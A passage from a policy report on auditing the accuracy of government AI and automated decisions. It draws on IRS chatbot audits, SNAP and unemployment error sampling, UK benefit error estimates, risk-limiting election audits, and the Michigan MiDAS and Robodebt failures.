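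The auditors examined the chatbot's answers, so their work was closer to an output audit than the inspections in Ontario or at Veterans Affairs. They identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot handled inadequately, and the IRS began to fix them. These counts are useful for making repairs, but the auditors would also need to know how often taxpayers ask each question to calculate an error rate, since one bad answer about payment plans could affect more people than 20 bad answers to obscure questions.

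The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS had expanded its chat services and credited them with saving time and reducing phone calls without ever assessing their accuracy or effectiveness. The agency's performance data could not support those claims. One record showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS had also logged 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats, and managers knew the totals did not match but had not investigated.

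A second report by the same inspector general, in September 2026, covered AI uses that the IRS classes as high-impact. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five cases had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write the checks down. They may well have done the work, but an auditor can't confirm an unrecorded test, and the next team can't repeat it when the model changes. The IRS agreed to standardise its checks and gave November 2026 as the date for completing impact assessments of the high-impact systems already in use.

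The agency's list of AI systems was also incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research. An agency can't sample a system's outputs unless it knows the system exists, so a missing entry can matter more than a badly designed audit.

### Twelve European countries

Twelve national audit offices, coordinated by Israel's, asked more broadly how well governments had prepared for AI. They worked from a shared list of more than 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published by EUROSAI, the European organisation of audit offices, combines the answers from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

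Many of the governments reported that AI had made them more productive. However, they had not consistently built monitoring and evaluation into their projects, and where they had performance indicators, these mostly measured efficiency. This will make AI look better than it is. Suppose a tool saves 20 minutes a letter, but 2% of letters contain an error that takes five hours to correct. Corrections then take an average of six minutes a letter, so a government that records only drafting time will report a saving of 20 minutes when the actual saving is 14.

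The offices also found that fewer than half the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, so most would struggle to work out what share of their spending goes to checking. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. The comparison relies heavily on questionnaires, and not every office could answer every question, so it is better evidence of what governments keep track of than of how well their tools work.

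### The rules that auditors test against

An auditor can fault an agency more easily when a rule specifies what the agency should do. Three sets of rules are relevant to checking AI output: a memorandum from the White House budget office, the EU's AI Act, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, the auditing section of the Australian government's AI technical standard.

| Rules | Status | Does the agency have to measure errors in outputs? |
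|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025; inspectors already apply it | Not explicitly. It has to monitor the performance of high-impact uses |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024; high-risk duties originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed | Not explicitly. It has to monitor high-risk systems, and the provider has to state their accuracy |
| Australia's Statement 4 | Criteria worded as "must", most details as "may" or "should" | Partly. Its regular checks should cover false or misleading output |

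The US memorandum applies to AI that serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects, for example on health and safety. VA OIG lists seven things an agency must do for such uses:

- test the system before deployment
- assess its impact
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train staff
- provide human oversight
- offer people a remedy or an appeal
- consult users and the public

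An agency could meet the monitoring duty by auditing outputs, or try to meet it by tracking response times and complaints. Much depends on how the agency classifies the tool, as the chatbots at Veterans Affairs show. A caseworker's summary might count as a principal basis for the decision or only as background reading. The IRS's AI policy partly addresses this by requiring a review of any claim that a tool presumed to be high-impact is not. The policy also allows pilot projects to proceed without some of the required safeguards.

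The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess eligibility for public benefits or to help examine asylum claims. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The provider must also state the system's accuracy and collect data on its performance in use. A public body that uses the system must monitor how it operates, report serious incidents and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act does not require that body to check a sample of outputs against the source documents.

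The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare material for a person's assessment, provided they do not profile people. A vendor could argue that this exempts software for summarising case files from the oversight duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, so an auditor has to establish which date applies before reporting a breach. EUROSAI found that all 12 governments had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines.

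Australia's standard comes closest to requiring an output audit, since the Digital Transformation Agency expects agencies to keep checking for output that is factually wrong, nonsensical or misleading. The standard also calls for independent auditors and for records of who changed a system and why. But each agency decides how many outputs to check and how high an error rate to accept. The optional settings for an agency's logs include "enabling or disabling the capture of system inputs and outputs", so an agency that turned the capture off could have a record of every change to its AI system but no outputs for an auditor to sample. New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring software, covered in the next sections, are narrower but prescribe a calculation.

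## Random checks of benefit payments and election counts

Most rules on government AI let the agency decide whether to measure how often its outputs are wrong. Benefit agencies in the US and the UK have measured errors in their payments for decades by investigating random samples, and some US states check election results against randomly drawn paper ballots. These checks have run long enough to show how an output audit works and how it can fail.

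| | US food assistance | US unemployment insurance | UK benefits | Election results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sampled | One household's benefit for one month | One week's payment to one claimant | One claim | One paper ballot |
| Sample size | 300 to 2,400 a year in each state, plus 150 to 800 refusals and terminations | 360 or 480 a year in each state, plus 450 denials | Claims for five or six benefits each year | Depends on the margin, for example about 600 for a 10-point lead |
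| Who rechecks the checkers | Federal reviewers, on up to 400 payment cases a state | Federal regional offices, on about 20 cases a state | The National Audit Office, when it audits the accounts | Usually observers |
| What errors trigger | A correction plan and, from October 2027, a bill for the state | Mainly correction plans | A qualified audit opinion | More ballots, up to a full hand count |

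### Food assistance in the US

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government has historically paid for all the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and for how much. State reviewers investigate a random sample of those decisions every month. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires a state with at least 60,000 cases to do 2,400 reviews a year. The state can do 1,020 instead if it promises not to challenge the result over the sample's size.

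Reviewers may not replace a selected household with another, so they can't swap a difficult file for an easy one. They also check a separate sample of refusals, suspensions and terminations, because a sample of payments would miss families the state wrongly turned away. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then rechecks some of each state's cases under eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*. A state that disputes a finding can take it to an arbitrator who had no part in the recheck. The federal government reimburses part of the cost of the reviews, but neither set of rules includes a figure for it.

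The resulting error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits, so the two can't cancel out. According to the Mayors Alliance to End Childhood Hunger (2026), the rate excludes errors of $58 or less, and most errors are mistakes by officials or recipients, not fraud. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026), down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025).

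A rate of 6% or more obliges a state to submit a plan for correcting its errors, and a state whose rate stays high for two years can face a financial penalty. A 2025 law added a much larger consequence. From October 2027, states will pay a share of the benefits themselves, on a scale set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026):

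| State's error rate | Share of benefit costs the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For a state that distributes $1 billion a year, a rise in the measured error rate from 5.9% to 6% would cost $50 million. A sample can't measure the rate that precisely. If the rate were simply the share of cases with an error, a state with a true rate of 5.5% that reviewed 1,020 cases would measure 6% or more in roughly one year out of four. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) find in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that chance alone will make states' bills vary considerably from year to year. For the first year's bill, a state can use the lower of two annual rates, which reduces the problem, but each later bill will depend on a single year's rate.

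The scale makes an exception for states with payment error rates of 13.33% or higher, whose cost share is delayed by at least a year. A state at 13.2% could therefore owe 15% of its benefit costs in fiscal year 2028 while a state at 13.4% owed nothing.

Congress was still arguing over the scheme in December 2026. A Senate committee had approved a one-year delay for every state. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes the delay because it would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for their mistakes. CBPP (2026), a think tank that campaigns for anti-poverty programmes, argues that the scheme itself encourages states to lower their error rates by denying help to eligible people. The sample of refusals could reveal whether that happens. But the amount a state owes depends only on its payment error rate, so a state that wrongly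 refused more people would not pay more.

### When states had a reason to find fewer errors

The SNAP checks have already failed once, in a way that choosing the right sample size can't prevent. The reported error rate fell from 4.36% in 2009 to 3.20% in 2013, a year of record enrolment, according to congressional testimony by Harden for USDA's inspector general. States with low rates could earn bonuses. In 2014 USDA began to doubt the data and examined the quality control systems of all 53 state agencies (including those of Washington, D.C., Guam and the Virgin Islands). According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, the department found problems in 42 and could not validate their figures. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016.

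Wisconsin and Virginia each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle accusations that they had doctored their SNAP error data to win bonuses and avoid penalties, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*. When the national SNAP error rate was next published, for 2017, it was 6.3%, up from 3.66% in 2014. USDA believed the rise came from better measurement rather than more errors, according to FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported*. If USDA was right, and the true rate in 2014 was also 6.3%, the earlier checks detected only about 58% of the errors by value.

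Federal reviewers rechecked state cases throughout this period. A likely weakness is that they work mainly from the household's file and the state reviewer's records, so they can miss whatever that reviewer left out. The rules allow them to phone or visit the household but do not require it.

USDA (2018) describes new controls, including regular examinations of how states run their reviews. Current rules call for examining at least two state systems a year where practicable, and covering all 53 at that minimum pace would take more than 26 years. Meanwhile, states' financial incentive to underreport errors has grown. The bonuses that USDA withheld during its investigation totaled $31 million for all the states involved. A single state with $1 billion in benefits could now save more than that by reporting an error rate of 5.9% instead of 6%. A public body would create the same problem on a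 smaller scale if it rewarded a team for low AI error rates and had that team check the AI's output.

### Unemployment claims

US unemployment insurance has a similar system with much weaker penalties. The system grew out of a 1979–80 study that thoroughly investigated a small sample of claims and found far more errors than anyone had reported, according to the Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395* (2005). Random audits began in five states in 1981 and had reached 46 by 1984.

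State investigators now draw a random sample of paid unemployment claims each week, usually nine. They check the claimant's past wages, why the job ended and whether the person was looking for work. According to the Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*, they question the claimant, contact former employers and compare the claim with a national register of new hires. Each year they also review 150 denials of each of three kinds, but they check only the reason the agency gave for the denial.

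The cost of this system is unusually well documented. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) estimates that each paid claim takes 10.2 staff hours, with 6.6 spent on the investigation and the rest on recording, reviewing and reporting it. The department's *Training and Employment Notice No. 10-25* (2026) still uses the 10.2-hour figure. Across 47,164 paid and denied claims a year, state staff time costs about $23.0 million, or $490 a case. Including the time of claimants and employers brings the total to $32.5 million. The states paid out $26.9 billion in benefits in the 2023 reporting year, so the staff cost was less than 0.1% of that amount.

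Much of that time goes to checking whether the information in the file is true. An output audit of AI summaries usually checks only whether the summary matches the file. If an employer gave a false reason for a dismissal and the AI repeated it accurately, the summary would pass. The AI audit therefore takes less time, but its error rate covers only the tool's mistakes, not every mistake in the decision.

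About 19% of the claimants in the paid sample did not answer the investigators' questions. Investigators found improper payments in 25% of those cases and in 14% of the others. Part of the gap may arise because failing to answer can itself affect eligibility. Excluding these claimants would have cut the measured share of cases with improper payments from 16% to 14%. An audit team that skips AI outputs whose source documents are hard to find could understate the AI's error rate in the same way.

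The results for individual states are fairly rough. An example report in the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) shows an overpayment rate of 11.6%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, based on 383 cases. That is precise enough to show that a state has a serious problem, but not to detect a modest improvement.

The federal recheck is also small. Under the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Monitoring Handbook* (2009), regional offices re-examine about 20 cases per state each year and can alternate between paid and denied claims. If they found no errors in 20 cases, the state's investigators could still be getting up to 14% of cases wrong, at 95% confidence. If they found none in 400, the upper limit would be about 0.75%.

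The error rate is no lower after two decades of measurement. Overpayments were 9.70% of benefits in 2004 and 12.65% in 2025, after a peak of 21.07% in 2022, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. Since 2014 the figures have excluded some overpayments that state law treats as technically proper, so the 2025 rate would probably be higher under the old definition. The rate might have risen further without the audits, but an output audit probably won't improve an agency's AI tool unless someone acts on the findings.

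### The UK's yearly estimate and its targeted reviews

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), whose consultation was used to test Consult, spent £311 billion on benefits and State Pension in 2025-26. It estimates that it overpaid 3.2%, or about £9.9 billion, compared with 3.3% the year before. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP samples claims for five or six benefits each year. For the other benefits, it uses the rate from an earlier year or, if it has never measured one, the rate for a similar benefit. The benefits it sampled for 2025-26 made up 91% of spending. An agency with a dozen AI tools could similarly audit the most heavily used ones every year and the rest in rotation.

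The 3.2% would be a misleading benchmark for such a tool because fraud accounts for £6.8 billion of the overpayments and claimants' own mistakes for another £2.0 billion. The nearest equivalent to an AI error is what DWP calls *official error*, where the claimant supplied the right information and the office got the payment wrong. Overpayments of that kind have stayed between 0.3% and 0.4% of spending since 2019-20, and underpayments between 0.4% and 0.5%.

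Even in these checks, how to classify errors and which ones to count are matters of judgement. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, even though its own computers hold the information. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. DWP also leaves out of its error figures £3.7 billion that people missed because they had not reported a change, such as a worsening condition. The auditors accept this because nobody is legally entitled to the extra money until they report the change, but the published rate therefore covers only some of the ways people receive the wrong amount.

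The overall rate can also mislead. Overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, fell from 9.7% to 8.5% in 2025-26, yet the rate for all benefits barely changed. More people had moved onto Universal Credit, which still has one of the highest error rates, and overpayments of a disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, rose from 1.3% to 2.3%. An AI tool's overall error rate could likewise stay flat while the tool improved, if staff started giving it harder cases.

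Each year the head of the National Audit Office uses the estimate to tell Parliament whether DWP spent its money as the law intended. If the errors are too large, the auditor *qualifies* the opinion, stating publicly that part of the spending fails this test. This has happened for 38 years in a row, although the current qualification excludes the State Pension, where errors are small.

The auditor has used a threshold of 1% but is considering a higher one for 2026-27, because it concluded that getting below 1% isn't feasible without redesigning benefits or paying for far more intensive controls. There is a good case for the change, since DWP fails the current test every year and the result doesn't show whether the year was good or bad. The risk is that a threshold based on what DWP can achieve will depend heavily on DWP's own account of its controls. The auditor is therefore examining those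 controls first, starting with Universal Credit. A public body setting an acceptable error rate for an AI tool must likewise choose whether to base it on what the tool can achieve or on how much error the people affected can tolerate.

DWP also runs *targeted case reviews*, in which staff check Universal Credit claims that are likely to be wrong and correct any errors in individual payments. The yearly estimate, by contrast, measures how much is wrong overall.

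The amount that such reviews save would rise if staff got better at finding errors or if there were more errors to find, so it can't show whether payments are becoming more accurate. Only the random sample can show that the Universal Credit rate fell. The auditors attribute most of that fall to less fraud over earnings, such as undeclared self-employment income, but do not work out how much of it the targeted reviews achieved. DWP has also used a machine-learning model to pick out possible fraud, which the next section covers.

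### Risk-limiting audits of elections

An election audit has to establish whether the reported winner won, which doesn't require estimating an error rate. A *risk-limiting audit* checks the outcome by examining randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence is strong enough. Officials first set a *risk limit*, the largest chance they will accept of confirming a wrong outcome. Under the definition in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), the limit must hold whatever the true vote was. With a 5% risk limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count if the wrong candidate was declared the winner. The risk limit is not the chance that the wrong candidate won.

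The best-known version for two candidates, called BRAVO, works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and read it by eye.
3. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the score by the winner's reported share of the vote divided by 0.5. If it is for the loser, multiply by the loser's reported share divided by 0.5.
4. Confirm the result once the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit.
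5. Otherwise draw again. If the score never gets there, count all the ballots by hand and let that count decide.

*ClipAudit* (2017) gives an example with 50,000 ballots, a reported split of 60% to 40%, and a risk limit of 10%. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.2, each ballot for the reported loser multiplies it by 0.8, and the audit stops when the score reaches 10. If the first 115 ballots split 69 to 46, the score is 1.2^69 × 0.8^46, or about 10.1. Officials can then stop after reading 0.2% of the ballots.

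The risk limit holds because the score is hard to raise when the reported outcome is wrong. If the vote was really a tie, half the ballots multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so on average it doesn't change. In the same way, someone who starts a fair betting game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse than fair. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) gives the formal argument and explains why officials can look at the score after every ballot without weakening the guarantee.

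The average number of ballots needed when the reported result is right is approximately

2 × ln(1/α) / m²

where α is the risk limit and m is the margin, the difference between the candidates' shares. In the example, this gives 2 × 2.303 / 0.2², or 115. The formula appears in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), which Philip Stark, the statistician who introduced risk-limiting audits, co-wrote. With a 5% risk limit it gives these averages:

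| Margin | Ballots needed on average |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

Halving the margin of victory quadruples the number of ballots officials must check. The total number of ballots cast usually matters little, as with other random samples. Checking the average number of ballots an audit needs is enough only slightly more than half the time, so officials who want a 90% chance of finishing with their first batch should draw two to four times that number.

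BRAVO can also waste a lot of effort when the reported winner is right but the reported margin is wrong. If officials had reported 70% to 30% in the example and the true split was 60% to 40%, the score would tend to drift down, and the audit would very probably end in a hand count of all 50,000 ballots. *ClipAudit* proposes a method that doesn't depend on the reported margin. When that margin is accurate, the method needs somewhat more ballots than BRAVO, an average of 143 in the example compared with 119.

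### What carries over to AI output

The stopping rule works for any AI output that a reviewer can mark right or wrong. Suppose an agency wants to show that a tool's error rate is below 5% and expects it to be about 1%. Each correct output multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. The agency stops when the score reaches 20, which gives a 5% risk limit. It can stop after 73 outputs if all are correct, and each error adds about 40 outputs to the number it must check. A fixed sample would need only 59 outputs, all correct, to support the same claim. But if that sample contained one error, the agency might be tempted to keep drawing until the figures looked better, which would invalidate the 5% limit. The election method avoids this problem by setting the rule for continuing in advance.

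An election audit confirms the total without showing that the machine read every ballot correctly. Similarly, when officials use AI to rank the themes in a consultation, a theme with a large lead will stay on top even if the AI marks many responses with the wrong themes. Where the ranking is close, as it was for the top two themes in Scotland, officials would need to check far more responses. Barring referrals are different because accurate summaries of other people's files don't help a person whose own summary is wrong.

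Other practices from the benefit checks are also worth copying, such as banning substitutions for sampled cases, sampling refusals as well as payments, and having outsiders recheck some of the cases. If an AI tool sorts referrals into urgent and routine, for example, the team should also sample the routine ones, where a wrongly downgraded case would otherwise go unnoticed. Drawing a few cases every week, as the unemployment investigators do, suits AI tools particularly well because a vendor can change a model at any time, whereas ballots stay the same during an audit.

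A definite right answer is much harder to reproduce in audits of AI output. A ballot nearly always shows whom the voter chose, and benefit law fixes what a household should receive, so an arbitrator can settle a dispute by applying the rules. In the DWP consultation, pairs of reviewers produced identical lists of themes for only 65% of responses, and no regulation determined who was right when they differed. Payment errors are also measured in dollars or pounds, so auditors can add them up and ignore the trivial ones, but no such unit exists for comparing a misspelt name with a missing complaint.

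An agency can set a fixed rule for part of the task, such as requiring every barring summary to mention all earlier complaints, with their dates and outcomes. Two reviewers with the same file should then reach the same answer about page 41. They would still have to judge whether the summary gives the complaint enough prominence, so an error rate for prominence would depend partly on who reviewed the summaries.

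## Automated decisions whose errors went unmeasured

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department both used automated systems to accuse people of taking too much in benefits. Neither routinely checked a random sample of the accusations against the facts. Both systems used simple rules and were wrong far more often than the AI tools in the earlier sections, but Michigan's ran for nearly two years and Australia's for more than four.

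### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS searched Michigan's unemployment records for discrepancies, such as wages that an employer had reported for weeks when someone was claiming benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG* describes what followed:

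1. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, online or by post.
2. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud.
3. If the claimant did reply, some of the multiple-choice answers also produced a fraud finding, even when the person denied any intent to mislead.
4. The system demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
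5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the system could not assess. According to the state audit quoted by Gerdes (2016) in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, answering that they had needed the money could count against a claimant. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

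Some of the discrepancies were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency often spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest another cause. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data often left the system without the information it needed.

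Staff took part in about a third of the cases, but they could apply the same rules as the computer. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a later review of every finding that nobody had appealed:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approx.) |
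|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the rate was still very high. A consultancy had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended. Under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the system, which would have made it easier to agree.

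### How the errors came to light

Steve Gray, who ran a law clinic at the University of Michigan, and Luke Shaefer wrote to the US Department of Labor about the problems in May 2015. That August, the state agency's staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often, and the director had the automatic fraud findings turned off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. In November, the Department of Labor formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

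The public learned the error rate only in December 2016, 16 months after the shut-off. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings checked by then were wrong. That was 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

People still quote the 93% reversal rate from the agency's first 22,427 files, but the completed review put the rate for computer-made findings at 85%. If those files were part of the later total, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest, so the early cases were not typical. A random sample of 400 would have estimated the overall rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, whereas the first batch, which the agency read in an order of its own choosing, was off by 8.

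The findings covered 49,910 people, and the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A class action added $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The group was that small because the state's supreme court had limited it to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Michigan's Court of Claims approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the shut-off. Together the two sums come close to the $47 million that the computer system cost, excluding the staff time spent reviewing 62,784 cases.

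### What 50 checks a month would have found

If the agency had drawn 50 of the computer's fraud findings at random each month and contacted the claimant and the employer in each case, the first month's sample would have contained about 42 wrong findings, since 85% of findings were wrong. The estimated error rate would have had a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Even reviewers who caught only a third of the errors would have reported about 14. States spend roughly $490 on each case in their random checks of unemployment claims. At that price, the sample would have cost about $24,500 a month, or $540,000 over the 22 months, a little over 1% of the refunds and the settlement.

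Michigan's Auditor General found the central fault with a sample of about this size. Of the 60 fraud findings examined, from a total of 60,324, 46 concerned people who had not answered the agency's original request for information. Those 46 findings involved only 22 people, so they are weaker evidence than 46 separate cases, but the pattern is still clear. The auditors published this in April 2016, after the shut-off. They also concluded that the agency's attempts to contact claimants met state and federal requirements, so a check of compliance alone would have passed them.

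A sample could also have produced a much lower figure, depending on which answer was treated as correct. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for reversals in the cases that involved staff. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the fault was averaging quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, the agency had learned something new by contacting the claimant.

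| How an auditor might have judged the same cases | Error rate found |
|---|---|
| By the standard of the 2017 review | 47.5% |
| Accepting averaged wages as proof | about 13% |
| Accepting averaged wages and reading only the file | about 6% |

The errors an audit finds also depend on what it checks. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. An audit that checked only whether the agency had overpaid would have passed most of these cases.

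In the Department of Labor's view, a computer may not make a fraud determination at all. On that view, the system would have broken federal rules even if every finding had been right, and checking a sample of findings could not have fixed that. Some managers had heard objections early. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who led the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the court record which director received it. When the Department of Labor objected in September 2015, the director replied that the regulations contained no limit on fraud determinations by computer.

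A measured error rate of 85% would have been much harder to dispute than a legal opinion. But someone would still have had to act on it, so the agency would have needed a rule set in advance, such as stopping automatic findings once more than 5% of a month's sample is wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's government made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared what welfare recipients had told the benefits office with their tax records, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, which assumes that a person earned the same amount every fortnight over a period, often a whole year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that the method was inaccurate and inconsistent with the law on assessing income.

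A student might claim benefits from July to December with no earnings, graduate, and then earn A$26,000 from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the tax office would have a single figure of A$26,000. Robodebt would spread this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, making it appear that the student had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, identifies students and people without standard full-time hours as the groups the method suits least. A person could disprove the debt with payslips, but those might be several years old, and the scheme treated a lack of reply much as Michigan's did.

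The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It ended when the government conceded in a federal court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government later refunded more than A$700 million and cancelled unpaid debts. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and a further A$475 million in 2025. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

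Even if averaging had given the wrong amount in only one debt in ten, checking 50 debts against payslips would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of these errors, and would have found five on average. Repeating the department's calculation would have found none, because the computer divided by 26 correctly. But the team would have needed the payslips, and Michigan's agency found that employers were often reluctant to supply a weekly breakdown. An auditor who dropped those cases would have missed many of the ones that mattered.

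Every debt that rested on averaging alone was legally wrong, and a lawyer could have established that by reading a single file. Lawyers in the social services department had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Catherine Holmes, who headed the inquiry, found it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal. It had started as a budget measure, so an honest check would have threatened savings that the government was counting on. Audit teams are badly placed to report such errors when they answer to the managers who promised the savings.

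### Appeals as a source of error data

Both governments regularly received evidence of errors because people were challenging the decisions and winning. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), judges fully upheld only 8% of the Michigan fraud findings that came before them and 21% of the agency's other decisions. The backlog of appeals of all kinds reached more than 26,000 in April 2015. This evidence should have prompted an immediate check of the cases nobody had appealed.

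But an agency can't read its error rate from its appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, since those with a good case have more reason to bother. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency also pointed out that hearings often bring out facts the agency never had. A manager can therefore explain away almost any success rate. The number of appeals is no better a guide, as two invented agencies show:

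| | Clear letters, few errors | Confusing letters, many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 850 |
| Share of wrongly accused people who appeal | 30% | 4% |
| Share of everyone else who appeals | 2% | 2% |
| Appeals | 48 | 37 |
| Appeals that succeed | 30 (63%) | 34 (92%) |

The second agency makes more than eight times as many errors as the first but receives fewer appeals. A higher share of its appeals succeed, but the success rate is not a reliable estimate of the true error rate in either agency. In the first, 63% of appeals succeed, while only 10% of decisions are wrong.

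Michigan was much closer to the second agency. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeals ruling, lists five formal stages of challenge, from a request to the agency up to the state courts. Yet appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Many people didn't know they had anything to appeal. The agency sent Teddy Broe's notices to its website, which Broe had stopped checking once the benefits ended, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). It took Broe's tax refunds and at first rejected the appeal as late. Others missed their notices because they had moved. The letters that did arrive gave no reason for the finding that the person had lied.

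Appealing on time didn't always help either. Grant Bauserman promptly challenged a demand for $19,910, but the hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which then seized a tax refund. The agency declared its findings void in September 2015, nearly ten months after issuing them and three weeks after Bauserman sued.

Tribunal members in Australia correctly ruled against income averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, and several oversight bodies held inquiries. But the scheme continued, as each ruling settled only one person's debt and the department could go on averaging everyone else's income.

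Complaints are likely to expose even fewer errors in AI summaries. People who receive a debt notice at least know about the decision, but someone whose barring referral was summarised without page 41 may never learn that a summary exists. The Home Office's error inbox received reports of far fewer faulty asylum summaries than its specialists found by reading a small sample.

### New York City's bias audits

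Some rules require regular measurement of only one property. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The main calculation is the *impact ratio*, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require them to calculate it for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

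It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group and look excellent. An agency could make the same mistake with an AI summary tool if it checked only whether the tool omitted complaints equally often for men and women, and not how often it omitted them.

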